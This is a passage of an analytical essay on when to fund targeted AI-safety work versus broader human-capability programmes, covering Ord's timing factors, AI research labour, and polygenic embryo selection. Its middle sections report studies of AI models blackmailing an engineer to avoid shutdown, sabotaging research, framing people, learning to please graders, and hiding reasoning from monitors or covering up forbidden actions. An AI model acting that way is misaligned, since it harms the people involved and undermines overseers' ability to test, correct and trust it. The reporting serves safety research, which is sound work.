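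Ord's reply succeeds against Branwen's story. An AI-safety researcher can run experiments on the kind of system she is worried about, which nobody studying the Apocalypse could do. But knowing which technology is dangerous is different from knowing what to do about it. *Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something* (80,000 Hours, 2015) uses nuclear weapons as its example. People could have directly changed nuclear policy and the course of the Cold War in the 1940s and 1950s, but hardly in the 1920s. The article concludes that an altruist in the 1920s should have built capacity and institutions instead of waiting. In this example, direct work went from hopeless to possible in only about twenty years. So Ord's reply answers the comparison with 1500, but it doesn't show that specific work is useful when done twenty years ahead.

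Beckstead's own conditions for the telephone story are a better test. He told it to argue that people today should leave the pursuit of infinitely good outcomes to their better-equipped descendants. For the story to work, he says, future people must want rapid communication if it is possible at all, they must be vastly better at achieving it, and people today must have no very effective way to pursue it directly.

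For AI risk, the first condition mostly holds, since nearly everyone would rather survive. The second depends on when advanced AI arrives. People facing it in 2150 might be vastly better at handling it than we are, but most of the people facing it in 2035 would already be adults today. Supporters and critics of targeted safety work disagree about whether the third condition holds.

The telephone story also leaves out deadlines. If the telephone had arrived a century late, people would still have benefited from it, but a method for controlling advanced AI is worthless if it arrives after a catastrophe. General capability is therefore a safe investment only if it matures in time, and a donor can't check that without forecasting events that the argument assumes are hard to foresee.

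### How quickly forecasts get worse

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, summarises the evidence on long-range prediction. Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that political and economic forecasters, including well-qualified experts, often did very badly, and in some contexts little better than chance. The few studies that compare time horizons consistently find that accuracy falls significantly as the horizon lengthens. One, by Fye and colleagues (2013), concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses.

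Forecasts do become less accurate over longer periods, but some accounts exaggerate the decline. Tarsney points out that the experts in Tetlock's data stayed significantly above chance. Tetlock's later statement that their accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out" sounds as if nothing beyond five years is worth predicting. A funder who has to guess what AI developers will need in five years has poor information, but it is better than none.

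There are few data on forecasts much further ahead than that. The main survey of "long-term" forecasting counts anything ten years ahead or more, and many of the forecasts in it are vague, carry no probabilities, or are hard to grade for difficulty. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead. Researchers have therefore not measured accuracy over intervals as long as those in the three thought experiments, although Tarsney thinks it reasonable to expect accuracy to keep falling. He mentions the founders of family fortunes among the few people who may have predicted their influence on the distant future. They passed on largely money, which is a very general resource, so this exception fits the case for flexible resources.

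All of this counts against broad programmes too. A donor who funds school reform to improve decisions about AI in twenty years is relying on a twenty-year forecast, which has many more steps than a forecast about next year's evaluations. Two of Tarsney's conditions for any attempt at a lasting improvement are easy to overlook here. The improvement has to persist, and the world must not be about to reach the same state anyway. A reasoning course fails the first condition if the habits fade within a year, and a decision tool fails the second if a company would have released something just as good a few months later.

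### Ord's timetable

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord considers when each kind of work does the most good and identifies one general reason to wait and four reasons to act early.

The reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. His example is a woman who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the most serious risk, that her part of the AI problem was not the critical part, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she would have exposed herself to bad luck needlessly.

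Course setting means finding out whether a long effort is heading in the right direction, and changing direction if it isn't. Suppose a movement is training hundreds of specialists in one risk when it ought to be training generalists. More people will get the wrong training each year until somebody notices, so it is better to check early.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains, needing little upkeep, in what a person or organisation can do. Someone who plans to take a degree should take it at 20 rather than 50, because they will have more years to use it. Ord thinks an important form of self-improvement for an organisation is reducing its chance of collapse.

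Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year might buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting can do better, because recruits bring in further recruits. Ord thinks an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expects this growth to level off once the easiest people to reach have joined. He also warns that a movement growing too fast may change its values or fall apart.

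Serial depth is the number of stages that must be completed one after another. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If a safety problem requires a long series of discoveries, each depending on the last, hiring more researchers at the end won't make up for a late start. Ord is least sure of this factor, because the business examples he knows involve delays of a couple of years at most.

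He gives two rough estimates, neither based on data. He writes that it is "quite plausible" that nearsightedness makes specific research done now worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He also finds it quite plausible that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction produces ten times as much value. Together, these estimates make an early hour of growth or direction-finding worth about a hundred times as much as an early hour of specific research, so the ranking would hold even if the estimates were wrong by a good deal.

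Because of this gap, he advises people to put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade and to concentrate on specific research in the decades after that. Someone might begin a career in movement building, then gather flexible resources, and end in specialist technical work. He would still do some specific research early to help set direction or support growth, by finding out whether a risk is credible, giving the subject academic standing, or giving recruits and donors something concrete.

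All of this assumed that most of the AI risk was something like 25 to 35 years away. Ord took his dates from a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median for a subgroup of leading AI researchers was 2050. Ord also thought the 22nd century might well hold more existential risk than the 21st.

### The same reasoning with less time left

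Ord's decade of preparation ended in 2024. Even someone who still believed the 2014 survey would now be about 13 years from its earliest date and, on Ord's timetable, would already be moving into specific work. Many people now expect advanced AI sooner than that, and a shorter wait changes each of the five factors.

Growth loses the most. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. The table shows how one unit of resources grows at those rates, compared with money growing at 3%.

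| Years of growth | Money at 3% a year | Movement at 10% a year | Movement at 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 9.3 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 17 | 808 |

The last figure is unrealistic, because a movement would level off long before it grew 808-fold. But the table shows why Ord could speak in 2014 of hundredfold returns. To get even a tenfold return from compounding within five years, a movement would have to grow by about 58% a year. These figures leave out the first step, which can be worth a lot without any compounding. A week spent persuading one experienced engineer to change jobs may yield years of work.

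Training becomes harder to justify in the same way. Someone who has T years left to be useful and spends d of them training must become more than T ÷ (T − d) times as productive to gain by it. A two-year course breaks even if it raises productivity by 7% with 30 years left, by 67% with five years left, or threefold with three years left.

Nearsightedness should also shrink as the deadline approaches. Suppose Ord's factor of ten describes work done 30 years too early, and the loss builds up at a steady rate of about 8% a year. Work done five years early then loses only about a third of its value. If the tenfold gain from growth and course setting also builds up steadily over 30 years, the gain over five years is only about 1.5-fold. The hundredfold gap between preparation and specific work then shrinks to roughly twofold. That still favours preparation slightly, but one person's skills or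 one unusually good project could easily outweigh it. Preparation also has value only if somebody eventually does the specific work, so most effort has to shift to that work as the deadline approaches.

Foresight may not worsen at a steady rate per year, though, because it depends on how much AI changes. If developers get through thirty years' worth of expected change in five, a safety researcher at the start of that period is as nearsighted as Ord feared in 2014. Training and recruiting people still takes as long as ever. Early targeted work and early capability-building then both suffer, and the best choices are projects that produce results within a year or so and leave people able to move to other work.

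The number of stages that must be done in sequence limits targeted work too. If a theory of alignment needs eight such stages of about a year each, somebody with 30 years can wait, but somebody with ten should start now. With only five years, the project can't finish unless AI systems speed up the stages, so the effort should go to something with fewer sequential stages, such as monitoring.

Forethought reaches compatible conclusions in a different way. It finds outreach to school and university students much less valuable if full automation of AI research arrives by the end of 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. The same is true of supporting candidates for junior political office, who need years to rise to senior positions. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are worth most if automation arrives soon. Forethought adds that work aimed at an early date also builds a research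 community that can take up other problems if automation arrives later. It also notes that some preparation for a late date has to begin before everyone is sure the date will be late.

### Which capability programmes are flexible?

Ord's examples of general-purpose resources are political influence, advocates for the cause, money and earning potential. Nearsightedness does little to reduce their value, because people can decide how to use them once the problem is clearer. Most of them already belong to people who care about existential risk, and his main example of growth is recruiting more such people. None of his examples is a programme to make the population, or its children, better at thinking. The tenfold figure therefore can't simply be applied to forecasting courses, and certainly not to reprogenetics. It applies more naturally to training and recruiting for AI safety, which counts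 here as a targeted effort.

A human-capability programme shares the advantage if its results come early enough and people can redirect them. Forecasting courses for working adults do well on both counts. A civil servant who learns to put honest probabilities on events can use the skill on AI this year and on pandemics the next. However, most of the benefit goes to problems other than AI, unless the organisers choose their students with AI in mind, which makes the course a narrower project.

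Decision tools can be used for many subjects, but they become outdated quickly. The builders of a tool that helps officials check arguments, for example, have to guess what the next generation of AI systems will do unaided. Their effort could be wasted in two of the ways Ord describes, because somebody else might have done the work anyway, or might have done it more easily with later tools. The teams least at risk can swap the underlying model and keep what they have learned about how officials make decisions.

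Whether institutional reform prepares a government for unforeseen dangers depends on what the reformers build. A regulator with competent staff and the power to demand information can respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when it was set up. A law that fixes one technical threshold for dangerous AI relies on a specific forecast, even though it came out of an effort to improve government.

Reprogenetics is the clearest case of a specific long-range bet, because its benefits become general only once the children grow up. Until then, nobody can redirect the investment to another problem. Its supporters are betting that they are right about the science, the law and the parents, and also that human researchers will still be doing the work that matters when the children are adults. Ord's unlucky safety researcher faced the same problem over ten years. Some of the early laboratory work is less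 risky, because techniques for growing and editing cells have other medical uses even if no parent ever chooses an embryo for intelligence.

Two of Ord's factors conflict here. Nearsightedness favours waiting until it is clearer whether the children would grow up in time to help, while serial depth favours starting at once, because money can't make a child grow up faster and each year of delay now postpones the result by a year. Somebody who expects advanced AI around 2070 has good reason to take serial depth seriously. For somebody who expects it in the 2030s, an early start doesn't help, because even a child conceived today would still be at school.

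## Can targeted AI-safety work succeed with the people and AI systems now available?

If advanced AI arrives before another generation grows up, today's adults will have to make it safe with the abilities they already have and whatever AI systems they can use. Researchers disagree about whether they can. Some think alignment can be solved through experiment, like other engineering problems, and that AI labour (research done by AI systems in place of people or alongside them) will multiply what a small field can achieve. Others, including Yudkowsky, his co-author Nate Soares and Benson-Tilsen, think alignment depends on rare insight and must succeed on the first try, so people must become more capable first.

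### Experiment or insight

Today's AI systems misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and survive. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a now-standard routine at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers guess the cause of a fault, test the guess, change the training, and check whether the fault also disappears in situations the training left out. If advanced AI develops step by step from current systems, researchers can use each generation to correct their methods before the next.

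Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alignment is probably solvable, but *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can't yet tell when they have solved it. Alchemists who believed they were close to making gold, for example, had no idea how much they were missing. Like Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious failure to be fatal. They cite Einstein as someone who didn't need repeated failures, because he worked out general relativity from slight evidence. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might catch their own rationalisations so reliably that the plans they expect to work do work.

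They give two reasons for not handing the problem to AI. An AI that could solve a problem the best researchers can't would be capable enough to be dangerous. People also couldn't check its answer, because there is no known correct solution to compare it with.

Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks alignment lacks creative, careful thought, which more money can't buy. He compares the task to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in 15 years. He expects AI to speed up the most important research very little, because that research isn't limited by a shortage of code.

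The two sides disagree about whether results from AI systems that people can supervise will hold for systems that can out-plan their supervisors. Nobody can test this directly yet, so they could agree about every experiment so far and still disagree about it. But researchers can test a smaller version of the question by checking whether good behaviour learned in one kind of situation carries over to another.

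### Which training carried over

In 2025 Anthropic placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some acted in seriously harmful ways, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which summarises later research, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for one of its own models, Claude Opus 4.

Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in training was largely responsible. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, but in the dilemmas the model had tools and could act alone. They believe that, without relevant training, the model fell back on patterns in its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved AI.

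They compared several ways of filling the gap, mostly using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Developers measure text in tokens, which are word fragments.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations much like the tests, in which the AI declines to do harm | 30 million tokens | 15% |
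| The same kind of situations, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because roughly 10,000 examples of the right behaviour in nearly the right situation barely helped. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set while using about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in them had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own.

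The two kinds of training differed more outside the tests. Training on situations like the tests improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it removes the symptom that would alert researchers to the underlying fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Of the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best on a broader audit.

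Another method used stories about AI characters behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. It cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of trial-and-error training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

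These results count against the view that present-day researchers can make no progress on alignment. People of ordinary professional ability diagnosed a serious fault and found training that fixed it in situations unlike those it covered. But they found the best method by trying many sets of data, and they don't fully understand why it works. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of trial and error to be unavailable when it matters most. On their view, a more capable researcher would be valuable for predicting which method would work before anyone tried it.

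Kutasov and colleagues also caution that they have no systematic evidence about more capable models, and they don't believe these methods would stop a model learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating. Lindsey, writing at the same company seven months later, is more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

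### Learning to please the grader

A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores the model's outputs. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intend, but it could instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way.

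Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while users or developers prefer its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated:

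Grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that favours neither party has a gap of about zero. Using two copies matters because a single copy might adopt the style merely from how often its documents mentioned it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The gap tended to grow over the course of training. When the documents set users against developers and left the grader out, the gap stayed small. The training had therefore made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

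The pattern extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. Its documents had described either graders that reward honesty or graders that reward finishing the task. Which kind they described affected whether the model kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

Misaligned models that learn to please graders weaken the safety tests on which many narrow projects rely. Suppose a developer thinks a model is 80% likely to be aligned, and aligned models pass a test 99% of the time. If misaligned models pass only 30% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence to about 93%. If misaligned models have learned to please graders and also pass 99% of the time, confidence stays at 80% after a pass.

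The study covers one training run of one older model, before any safety training, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in released systems. But it shows that today's researchers can build instruments for faults that ordinary tests miss. To check their instrument, the researchers trained models to favour a known party and confirmed that the instrument identified the right party on short programming tasks. They also measured a model that other researchers had trained to exploit its scoring, and found a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

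### Looking inside the model

If an AI system's behaviour can mislead, researchers might do better to inspect the computation that produces it. Interpretability research does this, and its most ambitious aim is a complete account of how a neural network works. With such an account, researchers could come close to checking directly whether a system is aligned.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a full account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult to obtain. Lindsey says the team now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text has proved easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift from full reverse-engineering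 to practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The change is partly due to urgency. Researchers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey also mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to investigate these incidents now.

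This can reasonably encourage people who favour experiment, because a monitor can be useful before anyone has a complete theory. But two leading teams have also turned away from the research most likely to show whether a system is really safe. AI labour might remove the obstacle to that research if the obstacle is lack of time, but if it is lack of insight, more capable people would be most useful here, doing long and difficult work that a hurried field no longer prioritises.

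### What AI labour can already do

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025.

One recent case is the invariant subspace problem, which is roughly the question of whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Claude proved in five pages that the answer is no, by constructing a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and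 computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

AI is good at more than finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Benson-Tilsen attributes most of current AI's ability to copying what people have already worked out. That explanation is less convincing when AI systems solve problems that no person had solved. The results also weaken one of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments, because these systems have outdone the best human mathematicians without taking over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that solving alignment requires an understanding of minds and motives, which is more dangerous than skill with linear operators.

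Some of these results still needed human work. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they credited the main ideas entirely to AI and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

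METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested AI models on tasks closer to AI research. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a human expert about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

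Newer models also help people more than older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and anyone could check progress by timing the program.

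Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is ordinary work for a safety researcher. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal notes that METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so nobody can say much about how quickly models will improve at them.

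Even technical work is harder for AI models inside a company than on a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal, the estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times higher, which implies roughly nine and six hours. Real tasks, including much safety research, have unclear goals and require unwritten background knowledge.

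AI labour is nevertheless speeding up AI development. METR's study of Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. Readers can't fully assess that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

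Safety research also gains from AI labour. Claude drafted, reviewed and rewrote the advice conversations that worked well for Kutasov and colleagues. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method at least as good as its outside testers at finding weaknesses in certain safeguards. But if AI helps most where answers are easy to check, and capability research has more such answers, AI could speed up dangerous work more than protective work.

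### Why alignment research is harder to check

Nobody can yet define alignment for a superhuman system as precisely as a mathematician can state a theorem. Once a theorem is stated that precisely, a program can check each step of a proof. A plan for aligning such a system also has to work on systems that don't exist when people approve it, and those systems may detect that someone is testing them.

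Using one AI to check another doesn't always help. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting their early training examples with a preference model, a program that scores answers on how good they seem. The result was even worse than the 15% in the table. They think this program, like Claude itself, was poor at judging proper behaviour in those situations.

An AI system that has learned to please its grader would be a particularly troublesome safety researcher, because it would tend to produce whatever convinces its reviewers, whether or not it is correct. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 plans for making a superhuman system safe, ten of which would work, and reviewers recognise nine of those ten. The value of the exercise then depends on how many of the 990 that would not work the reviewers also approve.

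| Share of bad plans that reviewers accept | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Chance that an accepted plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1% | 9 | About 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 1 | 90% |

Ten times as much AI labour would produce ten times as many plans of each kind and leave the last column unchanged. Only better plans or better reviewing can raise its figures. In mathematics, a proof checker accepts almost no false proofs, so people can let AI generate a very large number of attempts.

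Reviewing might improve without anyone becoming more able. If two people each wrongly accept 10% of bad plans, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve cuts the rate to 1%. The chance that an accepted plan works rises from 8% to about 45%, even though the pair also rejects a few more good plans. More reviewers help much less if they all find the same bad argument persuasive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of shared error and use the alchemists as their example.

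Researchers can also turn some questions about alignment into questions with known answers. Højmark and colleagues did this by building models with a known fault and checking that their method found it. AI systems could run thousands of such exercises, and people could score the results easily. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself, especially in a system more capable than any built so far.

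Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about philosophy and AI safety, thinks the hardest parts of alignment are philosophical, such as deciding what it means for an AI to respect people's values when those values conflict or when people would change them on reflection. He warns that unless AI becomes better at philosophy, alignment research will have to wait for people to solve these parts. Dickens similarly calls for deeper engagement with technical philosophy and regards the industry's reliance on AI to solve alignment as a failure of human oversight.

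In *Teaching Claude Why*, the last step of preparing the advice conversations was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The method therefore depended heavily on the constitution's description of good behaviour, and the experiments can't show whether that description is right. The constitution's writers can correct mistakes as users of a chatbot find them, but with a more powerful system they would need to get the important parts right before people lost the ability to overrule it.

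Dai's view supports targeted projects as well as human-capability programmes. He recommends work on making AI better at philosophy, and he also supports slowing AI development to leave time for improving human intelligence, rationality and philosophy. But people who aren't sure what good philosophical reasoning looks like will have trouble training an AI to do it, and METR's result on philosophical arguments suggests that such training is still behind.

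### Would AI labour make more capable people unnecessary?

At first, AI labour could make capable people more valuable. Suppose 80% of the time on a safety project goes to checkable work, such as coding and running experiments, and 20% goes to judgement. Without AI, people who are twice as fast at judgement finish the project only about 11% faster. If AI does the checkable work ten times faster, the project takes 28% of its original time, and most of that is judgement. Doubling the speed of judgement then cuts the total to 18%, which makes the project about 56% faster.

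Hiring more researchers might produce the same gain, if they can divide the judgement between them. More capable people are worth paying for only if the work needs something that a larger group of today's researchers can't supply. That could be an original theory of alignment, though the mathematical results give some reason to expect original ideas from AI. It could also be the ability to recognise a convincing mistake, which AI has demonstrated less. If that ability is what's missing, programmes that improve judgement would be more useful than programmes that only produce faster problem-solvers.

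The advantage disappears if AI learns to judge as well as it solves problems. Opus 5.5's progress at designing evaluations shows how quickly that might happen, possibly before any programme could produce many exceptionally capable people. People would still have to decide when to trust the AI's judgement over their own. A few very good judges might be enough for that, but they would have to be available when the decision arises.

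In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that smarter people could do more than check the work of AI. Even if these people failed to solve alignment, they could design better treaties, policies and institutions. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that even greatly enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and that governments must first stop the development of ever more powerful AI. Stopping it is a targeted project that people would have to carry out with their present abilities. A funder who accepts their view of how difficult alignment is therefore has a reason to support work on a halt before, or at least alongside, work on human intelligence.

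## How much could programmes raise human capability, and how soon?

Anyone who thinks today's researchers can't make advanced AI safe needs to know how much more capable people could become, and when. A forecasting course can sharpen working adults' judgement within weeks, but only slightly. Reprogenetics might eventually produce people more able than anyone now alive, but they would first have to grow up. Their childhood adds to the programme's lead time, which is the number of years between starting it and its first useful effect on AI risk.

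### Polygenic scores

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers estimate each variant's effect by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They then add up the estimates for the variants in a genome to get its polygenic score. According to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*, these scores explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes.

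Some of that accuracy comes from family circumstances. Parents with high scores tend to have more education and money, so a child with a high score often has a favourable home as well. Siblings share a home, and each inherits a random selection of their parents' variants. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better on tests, differences between homes can't be the reason. Only within-family accuracy, meaning how well scores predict differences between siblings, matters for choosing embryos, because a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same family.

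In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues studied twins born in England and Wales. Among unrelated young adults, those whose polygenic score was one standard deviation higher did 0.30 standard deviations better on tests of general ability. (A standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points on the IQ scale.) Between non-identical twins, the difference was only 0.15 standard deviations.

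In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, Wolfram and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger score. They tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a British health database, and found an effect of 0.36 within families and 0.41 in the wider population. The ability test had only 13 questions, so luck affected the results. After correcting for that and adding a smaller group of American children, they estimated the within-family effect at about 0.45, three times the figure from the twins.

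The higher figure calls for caution because the score underlies a commercial product and Wolfram and colleagues kept secret how they built it. The journal's editors acknowledged that nobody can independently verify the score's accuracy without those details, and one reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the paper if they stayed secret. Still, both results could be right, because Lin and colleagues used an older score and made no correction for imperfect tests.

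The newer score also works less well outside the European-ancestry group it was trained on. Its effect was 66% as large among African American children and 59% as large among East Asian American children, though the second figure comes from only 136 children.

### Choosing one embryo from several

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body, takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and transfers the embryo with the best score. Compared with choosing at random, the average gain is:

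Gain = selection factor × spread of predicted IQ among the embryos

The selection factor is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. It is 1.54 standard deviations for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred. The spread is 15 points × 0.71 × the within-family effect. The 0.71 is the square root of one half, because siblings' scores have half the variance of unrelated people's.

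Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) made the best-known early estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They assumed a spread of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, for the best of ten embryos. A blog post about their table, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), describes this gain as the difference between a clerical and a professional job. But a spread of 7.5 points requires a score that explains half of all differences in IQ, and no existing score explains nearly that much. Even on that assumption, Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

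A sceptical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, assumes that the usual kind of polygenic score could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families, which corresponds to an effect of 0.37. It estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain six IQ points. For comparison, one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by eight points on average. The 14% is based on imperfect tests, so the figure from Wolfram and colleagues, which is corrected for test error, can exceed it.

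The table applies the formula to all four assumptions.

| Embryos | Twin study (effect 0.15) | Sceptical ceiling (0.37) | Wolfram and colleagues (0.45) | Shulman and Bostrom (0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 points | 5 points | 6 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 2 points | 6 points | 7 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 10 points | 12 points | 19 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 12 points | 14 points | 23 points |

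Real clinics achieve less than this. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern Branwen notes that patients typically have about five embryos, and that the best one may not survive freezing or implant. Using the best score available in 2016, he calculated that selecting from ten embryos would in theory gain about three points, but that two groups of real patients would gain only 0.39 and 0.68 points. If the same share of the gain is lost today, the seven points in the table shrink to between one and two.

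An average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 11 points, a child with an expected advantage of seven points would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about two times in three. With an expected advantage of two points, the child would do so only slightly more than half the time. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* describes a similar test for height, which genetic scores predict better than they predict intelligence. The child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in only seven of 28 families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

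Companies already sell these predictions, and one of them, Nucleus Genomics, has run an advertising campaign in New York (Michigan Public, 2026). The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* assesses the technology as a medical screening test and finds the predictions extremely uncertain and the likely benefit perhaps a few IQ points. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examines breast cancer scores, warns that researchers haven't fully tested such scores on embryos. According to Branwen, the first baby from selection on several traits was born in mid-2020. That child is now about six, so nobody can yet compare the predictions with adult abilities.

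### Routes to larger genetic gains

The number of eggs limits embryo selection more than anything else. In vitro gametogenesis would remove that limit by growing eggs and sperm from other cells, such as skin cells turned back into stem cells. A couple could then choose among hundreds of embryos. The table suggests a gain of 5 to 14 points from 500 embryos with current scores, while Branwen expected 15 to 30 points in practice, allowing for better scores. Each extra embryo adds to the cost of testing, so at some point the gain from one more is not worth the money.

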